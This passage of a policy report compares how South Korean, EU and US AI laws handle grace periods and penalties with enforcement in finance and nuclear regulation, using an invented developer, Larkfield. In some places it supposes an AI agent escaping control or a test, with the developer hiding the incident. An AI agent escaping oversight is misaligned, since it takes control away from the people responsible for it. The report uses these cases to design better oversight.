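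The ministry opened a help desk instead. By late September it had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). It is a good sign that companies were asking, but eight months after the Act took effect, they still did not know what some of its basic terms meant. A law professor told 조 that binding legislation, rather than a ministry notice, should define high-impact AI more clearly.

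The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the ministry extends it. Officials aim to finish revised guidelines on high-impact AI that month, but may take until the middle of the year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The ministry could therefore start fining companies before it has explained the rule. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension for this reason on 8 December. It also cited a January survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing.

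The federation's complaint about unfinished criteria is fair. Companies' lack of preparation is a weaker reason to extend the period, because they have less reason to prepare if they expect an extension whenever they are not ready. The ministry could extend the period only for duties whose criteria it has not yet settled, and begin enforcing the clear ones, such as the duty to appoint a local representative.

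Opinion on the Korean approach is divided. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, praised it as a reference for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from an association of privacy professionals, argued that the government had neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. Korean legislators have not settled the matter either, and introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, one of which would let the state designate and manage high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

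### The EU's year without fines

The EU's AI Act gave model providers a one-year grace period. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. A provider could use that year to write its documentation and consult the AI Office.

Because the statute sets the date when fines begin, a provider could not expect to win more time by lobbying the AI Office. But the EU's one-year delay on fines had no exception for serious harm. If a provider had hidden a dangerous incident in October 2025, the Commission could not have fined it that autumn. The Commission could probably fine a breach that continued past August 2026, but it is less clear whether it could fine one that had ended by then.

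### The tools

Under *notice and cure*, the regulator tells a company what is wrong and gives it a set time to fix it before imposing any penalty. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days after notice from the attorney general. The risk is that companies will wait for notice before complying. If first breaches are never penalised, Larkfield loses nothing by filing only when asked. A legislature can prevent this by cancelling the daily penalty only for companies that come forward unprompted, or by limiting companies to one cure each.

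A *compliance order* turns a vague duty into a specific instruction. If a statute requires "adequate" testing, the regulator can order Larkfield to test by 1 June whether its model can help with cyberattacks. Neither side then has to argue about what "adequate" means.

Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that report their own breaches, as American nuclear regulators do for reactor operators. A company that thinks only about money will report if the share of the penalty it would still owe is smaller than the chance of discovery. If Larkfield thinks officials have a 20% chance of finding a breach, the reduction would have to exceed 80%, so halving the penalty would not be enough. When detection is poor, regulators have to waive nearly all of the penalty to get such a company to report.

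*Good-faith defences* protect honest mistakes. The versions in the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also require the developer's statement to have been reasonable, so a sincere but careless developer could still owe a penalty.

Guidance is the least visible of these tools. An agency can interpret a rule as requiring less than the legislature wrote, or announce that it will not look for certain breaches. Korean businesses had feared that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and the government considered softening the Act's investigation clause by decree, without clear criteria for the exceptions (Asia Business Daily, *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*). Its later plan would let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or judged a complaint unjust (Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*).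 Skipping needless inquiries is sensible, but "unjust" is a broad word, and the ministry that would interpret it also promotes the industry.

### A model in which a low standard reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a low safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist company then adapts it, for example for use in medicine, and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The paper assumes strict penalties, so a company must meet the minimum or leave the market.

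In the simplest version, the developer raises safety from zero to *b*₀ at a cost of *b*₀². The specialist raises it further to *b*₁ at a cost of (*b*₁ − *b*₀)², and the product earns *b*₁. If the two companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, bringing it to 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in the market. Final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, while a minimum of 0.30 would change nothing, because the developer would earn more by continuing to invest.

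Minimums for both companies can raise safety instead. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, final safety doubles to 1.0 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked this result without regulation, but neither could trust the other to invest enough. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some low minimum on the specialist alone reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

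"Weak" here means a low standard, not a light penalty. The model doesn't include hidden breaches, warnings or grace periods, so it is not evidence that small fines make AI less safe. It is more relevant to guidance that lowers a standard and to laws that put most duties on the companies that adapt AI models. It also treats safety as a single number that customers pay for. If customers can't tell safe AI from dangerous AI, the unregulated companies would invest less in safety than the model assumes, so a low minimum standard could displace less of that investment.

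### A late form and a hidden incident

A grace period does little damage when a company can fully repair the breach. If Larkfield registers 90 days late, officials receive the names and addresses they should have had earlier. They lose three months of oversight, which matters if something went wrong in that time, but a warning and a new deadline will usually be enough.

Suppose instead that Larkfield loses control of an agent and tells nobody, although it must report the incident within 72 hours. A full report after 90 days would come too late to warn other developers whose agents have the same flaw. A 60-day cure period would make the 72-hour deadline almost meaningless, because the company could wait for a notice and then take another two months to report.

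South Korea's exception for serious social harm would not reliably help. Officials may investigate after a death, but an incident report is most useful after a near miss. If a company hides a near miss while the ministry has deferred its investigations, the ministry may never learn that it had a reason to use the exception.

Autonomous agents shorten the time available for correction. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argued in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing agents' risks, because agents choose their own methods and act on them without human approval. They were writing mainly about companies that use AI in regulated fields such as finance, but regulators of frontier developers face the same difficulty. An agent can cause harm before the regulator has sent a first warning, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid works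 best when a regulator can misjudge a company once without serious consequences.

A legislature could defer fines without deferring investigations. Schuett and colleagues combined their flexible principles with close oversight by regulators and outside experts, and they assumed that frontier developers could cope with some legal uncertainty. A start-up with no lawyer has a better claim to a year of leniency than a company that spends billions on training. No company needs a grace period for the duty not to lie to a regulator. For incident reports, leniency should last days. A developer that reports on the fourth day and explains the delay might deserve only a warning, but one that stays silent for three months deserves more than that.

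## How finance punishes unregistered business and missing reports

AI regulators have hardly begun to punish late registrations and hidden incidents, but financial regulators have punished similar failures for decades. American law requires businesses that move money for the public to register with the government and report suspicious transactions. British law requires investment firms to report details of their trades to their regulator. Authorities have responded to breaches with civil penalties, criminal charges, outside monitors and limits on growth, often combining several in one case.

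### The duty to register and the crime of not registering

Section 5330 of title 31 of the United States Code requires a money transmitting business to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) within 180 days of starting up. The duty applies to cryptocurrency exchanges as well as money transfer shops, and to foreign companies that do a substantial part of their business in the United States. The penalty for failing to register is $5,000 per violation, and each day the failure continues is a separate violation, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). By 2023 the penalty had risen to $9,966 a day, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

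At that rate, Larkfield, the invented AI developer that registered 90 days late, would owe about $897,000, compared with $900,000 under the FRONTIER Act. Both sets of rules also treat false filings the same way. PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5330* explains that false or incomplete registration information counts as a failure to comply and carries the same daily penalty as not registering.

Unlike the AI laws, American financial law also imposes criminal penalties. Section 1960 of title 18 sets a maximum of five years in prison for anyone who "knowingly conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business is unlicensed if it operates without a state licence where state law makes that a crime, or if it has not registered with FinCEN.

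The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew what the business was doing. If the business lacked a required state licence, the section applies "whether or not the defendant knew" that the state required one, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 1960*. The section has no such phrase for federal registration, but prosecutors have generally argued that knowing what the business was doing is enough there too. Congress made the crime easier to prove in 2001, when it rewrote the section and added the present wording. An early version covered only a business "knowingly operated" without a state licence, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014).

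If an AI statute copied section 1960, a chief executive who knew that the company was training a very large model could go to prison for failing to register, even without knowing that the rule existed. Critics of overcriminalization object to this result. The Justice Department moved partly towards their view in April 2025, when it told prosecutors not to bring licensing or registration charges in cryptocurrency cases without evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and broke it wilfully. This higher standard is only an instruction to prosecutors, so a later administration can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

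### OKX and KuCoin

OKX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, pleaded guilty under section 1960 in February 2025. It had officially banned American customers since 2017. According to the Justice Department's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, it still served them from 2018 until at least early 2024, and they made more than $1 trillion in transactions.

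Prosecutors alleged that OKX knew it had to register, which is probably more than they needed to prove. Much of the evidence in the charging document, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Aux Cayes Fintech Co. Ltd* (2025), came from ordinary business records. A supplier of login codes billed OKX each month for tens of thousands of messages to customers in the United States. One employee told a would-be customer to put "United Arab Emirates and random numbers" on the identity form. When another employee suggested marketing to American day traders who would know how to disguise their location, a senior marketing officer replied with a thumbs-up. An affiliated exchange had registered with FinCEN, so the group could not easily claim that it was unaware of the rule.

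OKX forfeited $420.3 million and paid a fine of about $84.4 million. The fine was 25% below the bottom of the recommended range because the company had cooperated and begun to fix its controls. OKX said the forfeited money was the fees it had earned from American customers, according to Finance Magnates' *OKX Pleads Guilty to Illegally Operating in the US*. At $9,966 a day for six years, the daily civil penalty would have come to about $22 million, leaving OKX with nearly $400 million of those fees.

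The charge named only the company. OKX also agreed to keep an outside compliance consultant until February 2027.

KuCoin, a rival exchange, had pleaded guilty to the same crime a month earlier. It had about 1.5 million registered users in the United States and earned at least $184.5 million in fees from them, according to the Justice Department's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*. It forfeited those fees, paid a fine of about $112.9 million and agreed to leave the American market for at least two years.

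Prosecutors indicted two of KuCoin's founders along with the company, then agreed to defer the founders' prosecution for two years. Each founder gave up about $2.7 million and any role in running the exchange. Prosecutors normally drop deferred charges if the defendant keeps to the terms, so neither founder is likely to go to prison.

Smaller platforms have paid much less. In December 2025, FinCEN imposed a $3.5 million penalty on a peer-to-peer trading platform that admitted it had wilfully failed to register, guard against money laundering and report suspicious activity (Orrick's *FinCEN fines virtual currency platform $3.5M for BSA violations* (2025)). FinCEN alleged that the platform had handled more than $500 million of suspicious transactions. Criminal cases under section 1960 are uncommon. TRAC, a data service that tracks federal prosecutions, counted 14 prosecutions and 20 convictions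 in the 2026 fiscal year, apparently up to May (*18 USC Sec. 1960*).

### Unauthorised business in Britain and New York

Section 19 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated financial activity in the United Kingdom without authorisation or an exemption. Breaking that rule is a crime under section 23, punishable by up to two years in prison. The prosecutor need not prove that the defendant knew about the rule, but a defendant who took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence has a defence.

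This shifts the issue from what people knew to how careful they were. Suppose Larkfield's engineers expected a training run to stay below the compute threshold and were wrong. Under a rule like section 23, the company would escape conviction if it could show that it had checked the estimate properly and monitored the total during the run. It would have no defence if nobody had calculated the compute. The British approach therefore gives companies a reason to find out about the rule and measure their own activity, whereas under a wilfulness test alone, a company may be safer not checking.

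Under the British Act, an unauthorised firm also generally cannot enforce the contracts it made in breach of the rule, and its customers can reclaim their money. This civil consequence costs the state almost nothing. An AI statute could give customers of an unregistered developer a similar right to cancel, although customers who depend on the model might never use that right.

New York strengthened its administrative enforcement with a law that took effect on 5 December 2025. The head of the state's Department of Financial Services can now impose civil penalties for unlicensed acts under the banking law, double them if consumers are harmed, and order restitution, according to Orrick's *New York enacts law adding civil penalties for unlicensed acts* (2025). The same department will house the office that registers AI developers, where the penalty is a flat $1,000 a day whether or not anyone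 is harmed. Doubling that penalty when harm occurs would be a modest change, and the department will soon have experience deciding when a missing licence has caused harm.

### Suspicious activity reports

Registered businesses must also tell the government about their customers. They use a *suspicious activity report* to tell FinCEN about a transaction that may involve crime. A money transmitter must file one if a transaction, or a group of related ones, totals at least $2,000 and the business "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money came from crime, that the customer was trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction had no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts. Banks have a similar duty, and must also file a *currency transaction report* when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash.

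The words "has reason to suspect" stop a business from avoiding the duty by declining to draw a conclusion. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents comes with much the same safeguard.

FinCEN can impose a civil penalty for missing reports only if it shows that the business acted wilfully, a term that covers more here than in most criminal cases. Reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough, and FinCEN need not show that the business knew it was breaking the law. A legislature that uses "wilful" in both the civil and the criminal parts of an AI statute should say whether it means the same thing in each.

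### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, served more than 1 million American customers on its main platform without registering or filing any suspicious activity reports. FinCEN found well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported, some with terrorist groups, ransomware attackers and sites selling child sexual abuse material. Binance's former chief compliance officer told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to file such reports.

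Binance also gave false answers. In August 2019, it told a state regulator that it blocked users it determined were in the United States, but it let them in if they ticked a box certifying that they were not American.

Four federal authorities settled with Binance on 21 November 2023. The Justice Department brought criminal charges, and Binance pleaded guilty. FinCEN's case covered registration and reporting. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, acted over more than 1.67 million trades between Americans and users who were under sanctions or in sanctioned places. The fourth authority was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

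At least 95% of FinCEN's $3.4 billion penalty against Binance must have been for missing reports, given the maximum rates in FinCEN's order. Binance was unregistered from January 2018 to July 2023, which allows a penalty of about $20 million at $9,966 a day. It lacked an effective programme against money laundering for slightly longer, which allows about $143 million at up to $67,544 a day. But the maximum for *each* unreported transaction was at least $67,544, so 100,000 of them would allow more than $6.7 billion.

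Binance paid the Treasury $780 million of FinCEN's $3.4 billion penalty. FinCEN credited the $2.47 billion that Binance was paying to the Justice Department and the CFTC, and suspended the other $150 million on condition that Binance kept its promises. OFAC announced a penalty of $968 million, according to the IRS's *U.S. Treasury announces largest settlements in history* (2023). Binance's total bill was about $4.3 billion, less than the sum of the penalties the agencies announced, because those penalties largely overlap.

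The settlement also required Binance to leave the United States completely and to pay for an independent monitor for five years. FinCEN chose the monitor from Binance's candidates. A separate consultant had to review transactions from 2018 to 2022 so that Binance could file the reports it had missed. Such a review helps investigators build cases, but it comes too late to stop payments already made, such as a ransom paid in 2019. An AI developer that has hidden incidents could likewise be required to search its old logs and report what it finds, and other developers might still learn from the results.

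Binance's founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* (2023). The cryptocurrency site Coinlive reported that he agreed to a $50 million fine. The CFTC obtained a further $150 million from him and $1.5 million from the former chief compliance officer. Prosecutors asked for Zhao to serve three years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to four months.

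Zhao served the sentence and remained Binance's majority shareholder. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. FintecDaily's November 2026 profile, *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏*, put Zhao's fortune at $114 billion. His personal penalties come to less than 0.2% of that. The profile also reported that many critics saw the pardon as an exchange of favours, because Binance had business ties to a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had founded.

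Zhao's was one of 88 individual pardons in the president's first year back in office, more than half of them for white-collar offences, according to Auston-Babcock and Shannon (2026) in *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes*. The White House told them that it reviewed every request thoroughly and that the president was most interested in people whom the previous administration had overprosecuted. Whatever the merits of Zhao's case, his pardon weakens the argument for criminal penalties that nobody can relieve an executive of a prison sentence, because a president can. The founders of leading AI companies are as rich and well connected as anyone in cryptocurrency, so they might also obtain pardons.

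The pardon did not cover the company's settlements, so oversight of Binance now matters more than its founder's conviction. Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff have asked the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on that oversight after reports that the exchange had helped users evade sanctions on Iran (Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*). A monitor has little effect if the agency that receives its reports loses interest in them. Under its order, FinCEN can end the monitor's term early or extend it by up to a year.

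### TD Bank

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, was registered and regulated, but it failed to monitor transactions adequately for suspicious activity. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Senior executives had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which kept budgets from rising each year even as the bank's profits and risks grew.

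Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One brought in bags of cash and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. FinCEN found that TD had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. TD also filed more than 500 reports on large cash transactions that left out the gift-card network's organiser, which misled investigators about who was carrying the money.

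In October 2024 TD became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. It also pleaded guilty to other charges and agreed to pay the following sums.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.43 billion fine and $452 million forfeiture |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million |

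These penalties add up to $3.76 billion, but the Federal Reserve (2024) gave the total as about $3.09 billion. The difference is the credit the agencies gave for one another's penalties, $543 million from FinCEN and $123.5 million from the Justice Department. Crediting lets several authorities penalize the same failure without making the company pay every penalty in full. A developer that hid one incident from New York, Illinois and the European Commission could ask them to do the same, though three governments would find it harder to agree on than four agencies of one government.

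The Justice Department reduced TD's fine by 20% because the bank cooperated. It would have reduced the fine further if TD had told prosecutors sooner about relevant problems that came up during the investigation.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, also limited TD's growth. According to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024), the bank's total assets cannot exceed their level on 30 September 2024 while the order is in force. Banking Dive put the cap at $434 billion. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing its problems, the OCC can make it cut its assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. TD needs the OCC's agreement to open a branch, and its board must justify the bank's spending on the fixes before TD pays a dividend.

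AI law could adopt this kind of sanction, because it falls between a fine and a shutdown. TD's shareholders lost the growth that the "flat cost" budget had helped to pay for, though customers kept their accounts. A regulator could similarly bar a developer from training a larger model until the developer's incident reporting worked.

TD also received five years of probation and two monitors, one for three years under its plea agreement and one for four years under FinCEN's order (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The Federal Reserve required the parent company to move the staff responsible for complying with American anti-money-laundering rules to the United States.

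Prosecutors charged more than two dozen people, including two bank insiders, over the laundering schemes. In their announcement, they blamed senior executives for the budget rule but did not describe anyone charged as a senior executive.

In 2013 FinCEN and the OCC imposed concurrent penalties of $37.5 million on TD, which the bank met with a single payment, because it had not reported suspicious activity linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The Securities and Exchange Commission added a separate $15 million penalty (FinCEN). The conduct in TD's 2024 plea began in January 2014, within months of those penalties. Even after being penalized $52.5 million, TD evidently did not pay for a working system, though one bank's case cannot settle how well fines deter.

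### Faulty data feeds in Britain

Finance's nearest equivalent to a telemetry duty is *transaction reporting*. British investment firms must report their trades in many financial instruments to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) by the end of the next working day. Each report includes details such as the price, quantity, buyer and seller, and the FCA searches the data for insider dealing and market manipulation. Separate rules also require firms to report many derivatives trades to private data stores that regulators can search.

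These breaches usually come from faults in a firm's systems rather than a decision to hide anything. A programmer maps a field to the wrong code, or the firm fails to connect a new product to its reporting system, and the fault repeats with every trade. Goldman Sachs International and UBS each sent faulty reports, or failed to send them, for more than nine years from November 2007. UBS made 135.8 million errors, of which 49.1 million were reports of trades it did not have to report.

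The FCA can calculate a fine by starting with a set amount for each missing or faulty report. In a 2015 case against Merrill Lynch International, it raised this amount from £1 to £1.50 because it thought past fines had been too low to deter firms. The FCA then multiplies the total by a percentage for seriousness, adjusts the result for factors such as the firm's record and the need to deter, and takes off 30% if the firm settles early. A million faulty reports at £1.50 each would give a total of £1.5 million. At 20% for seriousness and with no other adjustments, the fine would be £300,000, or £210,000 if the firm settled early.

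The fines in the best-known cases look very different when divided by the number of reports.

| Firm and year of fine | Missing or faulty reports | Fine after discount | Fine per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch International, 2017 | 68.5 million | £34.5 million | 50p |
| Goldman Sachs International, 2019 | 220.2 million | £34.3 million | 16p |
| UBS, 2019 | 135.8 million | £27.6 million | 20p |
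| Infinox, 2025 | 46,053 | £99,200 | £2.15 |
| Sigma Broking, 2025 | 924,584 | £1.09 million | £1.18 |

The two small brokers fined in 2025 paid several times as much per report as the large banks. At the banks' rates, Infinox would have owed between £7,000 and £23,000, too little for most firms to notice. At Infinox's rate, Goldman Sachs would have owed more than £470 million for what was largely a software problem. The FCA evidently starts with the number of reports and then adjusts the total to an amount appropriate for the firm.

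AI laws would need the same flexibility. Suppose Larkfield must report the location of 10,000 chips every hour, and an engineer enters the wrong site code. In 30 days, the company would send 7.2 million false records. At £1.50 per record, that one mistake would cost it £10.8 million before any adjustment. It would make more sense to count the fault once, or to count the days until the company should have noticed it, and to reserve per-record penalties for companies that falsify records.

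Sigma's fault lasted from December 2018 to December 2023 and affected nearly all its reports. The FCA had already fined the firm in 2022 for failing to report other trades. A regulator that receives data every day can easily assume they are right, and so can the company that sends them. TD Bank had a similar fault in its internal systems. In June 2023, about 7% of its outgoing international transfers had "US" as the destination country, so its software checked them as domestic payments. Staff thought the error might be ten years old. Regular tests of the data against an independent record would have caught these faults much sooner than the threat of a fine did.

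### Long delays and few senior defendants

Binance settled about six years after its first breach, and OKX about seven years after it began to serve Americans unlawfully. TD pleaded guilty almost eleven years after the conduct covered by its plea began. Goldman Sachs was fined more than eleven years after its first faulty report. The firms kept operating throughout, both before officials knew of the problems and during the investigations and negotiations that followed.

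A penalty that arrives six years late still takes money from a bank because the bank is still in business. By then, an AI developer may have replaced the model several times or gone bankrupt, and the people who hid the incident may work elsewhere. Daily penalties help with the first of these problems only if the company expects to survive. AI regulators therefore have good reason to send a quick demand and impose a small automatic penalty at the start, and to leave the larger case for later.

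All these cases ended in settlements or unopposed fines. Settling avoided years of litigation but gave courts few chances to explain what the rules required. It also meant no court had to decide whether FinCEN could impose such large sums without a jury, a question that has become more pressing since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*.

Senior people mostly escaped prosecution. Zhao's four months in prison are the heaviest punishment any executive received in these American cases. *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* describes Binance's plea as the largest corporate settlement to include charges against an executive. In the OKX case, prosecutors obtained a conviction, half a billion dollars and a promise of cooperation without charging anyone at the company. To convict a manager, they would have had to show what that person knew, and the company might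 have stopped cooperating. Prosecutors of AI companies would face the same choice about whether to charge individuals. The statutory maximum is therefore a poor guide to the sentence an executive should expect.

### Reporting too much

A bank can lose billions of dollars for missing a suspicious transaction, but a needless report only takes time to write. American law also protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report. Banks therefore report doubtful cases to be safe, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf". His mathematical model shows that very high fines for missed reports can leave investigators with less useful information, because banks then report transactions they barely suspect, which makes the serious ones harder to find.

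FinCEN has tried to reduce the number of reports. In October 2025 it told banks that they need not file one merely because a cash transaction was close to the $10,000 reporting threshold. The FCA discourages unnecessary reports more directly in British transaction reporting, by counting them as errors.

AI developers have a different incentive from banks because they report on themselves, not on their customers. An incident report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or an emergency order against the company that wrote it. Developers are therefore more likely to report too little, and a higher penalty for failing to report might improve the information officials receive. Over-reporting is a greater risk where a report does the company no harm. For example, a cloud provider required to report customers' suspicious training runs would be in much the same position as a bank, and might report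 every large order.

### How far the comparison holds

Tens of thousands of banks and money businesses file reports with FinCEN, so it can spot a bank that files far fewer than others of its size. But there are only a handful of large frontier developers, and their models and methods differ. If one reports two incidents a year and another reports ten, officials cannot tell whether the first is safer or more secretive. However, a regulator with so few companies to watch can assign staff to each of them, and would have known about Larkfield much sooner than FinCEN learned of an exchange in the Seychelles.

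The number of transactions matters even more. FinCEN could reach $3.4 billion because Binance had failed to file more than 100,000 reports, each with its own maximum penalty. If an AI developer hid two incidents in a year, FinCEN's base rate would allow a penalty of about $135,000. The FRONTIER Act compensates with a much higher rate of $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that hid both incidents for 90 days could owe up to $180 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. A legislature that borrows finance's per-report penalties should take into account that they become large only when a great many reports are missing.

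Financial transactions also leave records with other people. A payment has a sender and a recipient, and cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger, so investigators could trace money from ransomware attacks to accounts at Binance. In contrast, an AI agent that escapes from a test and does no damage may leave evidence only in its developer's logs.

OKX and KuCoin had earned fees from each customer they served unlawfully, so prosecutors could calculate the gain from the breach and take it away. The gain from an unregistered training run is harder to measure. It may be a few months' lead over a rival, or a higher price from investors who did not know the company was breaking the law. Courts could still order a company to give up money it raised while hiding a run, but they would have to estimate how much investors would have paid if it had registered on time.

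## How nuclear regulators punish licence breaches and false records

Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and in that respect it resembles nuclear power more than banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses fewer than 100 power reactors, along with many smaller users of radioactive material, such as hospitals and companies that X-ray pipelines for faults. Its inspectors see only part of what these licensees do and depend on records and reports for the rest. The NRC can therefore treat a false record or a missing report as a serious breach even if nobody was harmed.

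### The laws behind the penalties

The NRC gets its main powers from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 234 lets it impose civil penalties itself. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) kept the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day because a government shutdown had left it without the inflation data needed to raise it. That is a little over a third of the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day.

Section 223 makes it a crime to wilfully break the NRC's safety regulations or orders. The maximum is two years in prison, or 20 if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Operating without a licence, the offence closest to breaking the superintelligence bill's pause, carries up to 10 years. Lying to the NRC carries up to five years under section 1001, the general false-statements law, so prosecutors can often seek a longer sentence for the lie than for the breach it hid.

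The duties are mostly in federal regulations. A reactor operator must tell the NRC about serious events within hours and normally send a written report within 60 days. Operators and their suppliers must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Section 50.9 requires information that an operator gives the NRC, or keeps because NRC rules require it, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The *deliberate misconduct rule*, section 50.5, forbids individual employees and contractors to cause a breach on purpose or to submit information they know to be false, so the NRC can act against an engineer who holds no licence.

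### From inspection to sanction

The NRC learns of breaches from inspections, investigations, licensees' own reports and workers' allegations. Staff then give each breach a *severity level*. Under the August 2025 Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025), level I is for breaches that had, or could have had, serious consequences for safety or security. Level II is for significant consequences, level III for moderate ones and level IV for breaches with little or no potential for harm. Breaches below level IV are minor, and the licensee only has to correct them.

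Staff choose the level by considering the actual and potential consequences, whether anyone acted wilfully and whether the breach kept the NRC from doing its job. A missing report can count as important for that last reason even if the licensee simply forgot it. Staff also consider what the report should have contained, so they treat failing to report a leaking reactor as more serious than failing to report a minor spill. *Wilful* includes *careless disregard*, where someone is unsure whether a rule applies and goes ahead without finding out.

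If a licensee fixes a level IV breach and takes steps to stop it recurring, the NRC normally just describes it in an inspection report. For levels I to III, the NRC usually offers a *predecisional enforcement conference*, normally open to the public, where the licensee can dispute the facts and explain what it has fixed. If the NRC still finds a breach, it issues a *notice of violation*, and the licensee normally has to reply with the reasons for the breach, its corrections and a date for full compliance.

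The notice may come with a proposed civil penalty. *Civil penalties*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires the NRC's executive director or a deputy to serve notice before starting penalty proceedings. In October 2026 the NRC proposed a $36,000 penalty for Acuren Inspection, whose staff in Alaska had not carried out required radiation surveys. The company had 30 days to pay, dispute the penalty or ask a neutral third party to review the case, according to *NRC Proposes $36,000 Civil Penalty Against Acuren Inspection* (2026). A company that disputes a penalty can eventually get a hearing before a licensing board, a panel of judges within the NRC, and can then go to court.

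The NRC stops an activity by issuing an order that changes, suspends or revokes the licence. It normally offers a hearing first, but an order can take effect at once if public safety requires it or if the breach was wilful. An operator that deliberately deceives the NRC therefore risks an immediate suspension even without an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend a model for deception alone.

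The NRC cannot prosecute anyone, so it refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. A May 2025 executive order told federal agencies to publish guidance on such referrals and to consider factors including the harm done and whether the person knew the conduct was unlawful. *Nuke Leniency?*, published by PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules, said the NRC's guidance made it clearer when and how the agency would refer a case.

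For operating reactors, the NRC rates most safety faults by colour, from green for the least significant to red for the most, and normally imposes no civil penalty for them. It still uses the severity levels for wilful breaches and for failures that impede its oversight. A reactor operator can therefore owe a civil penalty for hiding a fault that would not have led to one if reported.

### How a penalty can fall to nothing

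Suppose a pump fails a test at Marsh Point, an invented nuclear power station. The engineers know this but do not realise that the failure is reportable, so nobody tells the NRC. If the NRC had known, it would probably have begun a substantial inquiry, which makes the missing report a level III breach. The base penalty for a power reactor at level III is $180,000, half the level I penalty of $360,000.

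NRC staff start with Marsh Point's record. If the station has had no other breach of level III or above in the past two years or two inspections, whichever is longer, and nobody acted wilfully, they ask only whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. The penalty is zero if it did and $180,000 if it did not.

If Marsh Point has a worse record, the penalty also depends on who found the problem. The station earns credit if it found the missing report before the NRC did, and may earn credit even if the NRC found it first, provided the station could not reasonably have noticed it sooner. The penalty drops to zero if the station gets credit for both finding and correcting the problem, stays at $180,000 if it gets credit for only one, and doubles to $360,000 if it gets credit for neither.

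If a manager had told the engineers to keep quiet, the breach would be wilful and would rise to level II, where the base penalty is $288,000 (80% of $360,000). The NRC would then consider who found the problem, even if the company had a clean record. The wilful breach would be level I if the report would have led the NRC to shut the station down.

| What Marsh Point did | Honest mistake, level III, with a recent earlier breach | Wilful silence, level II |
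|---|---|---|
| Found and promptly corrected it | $0 | $0, unless the NRC decides otherwise |
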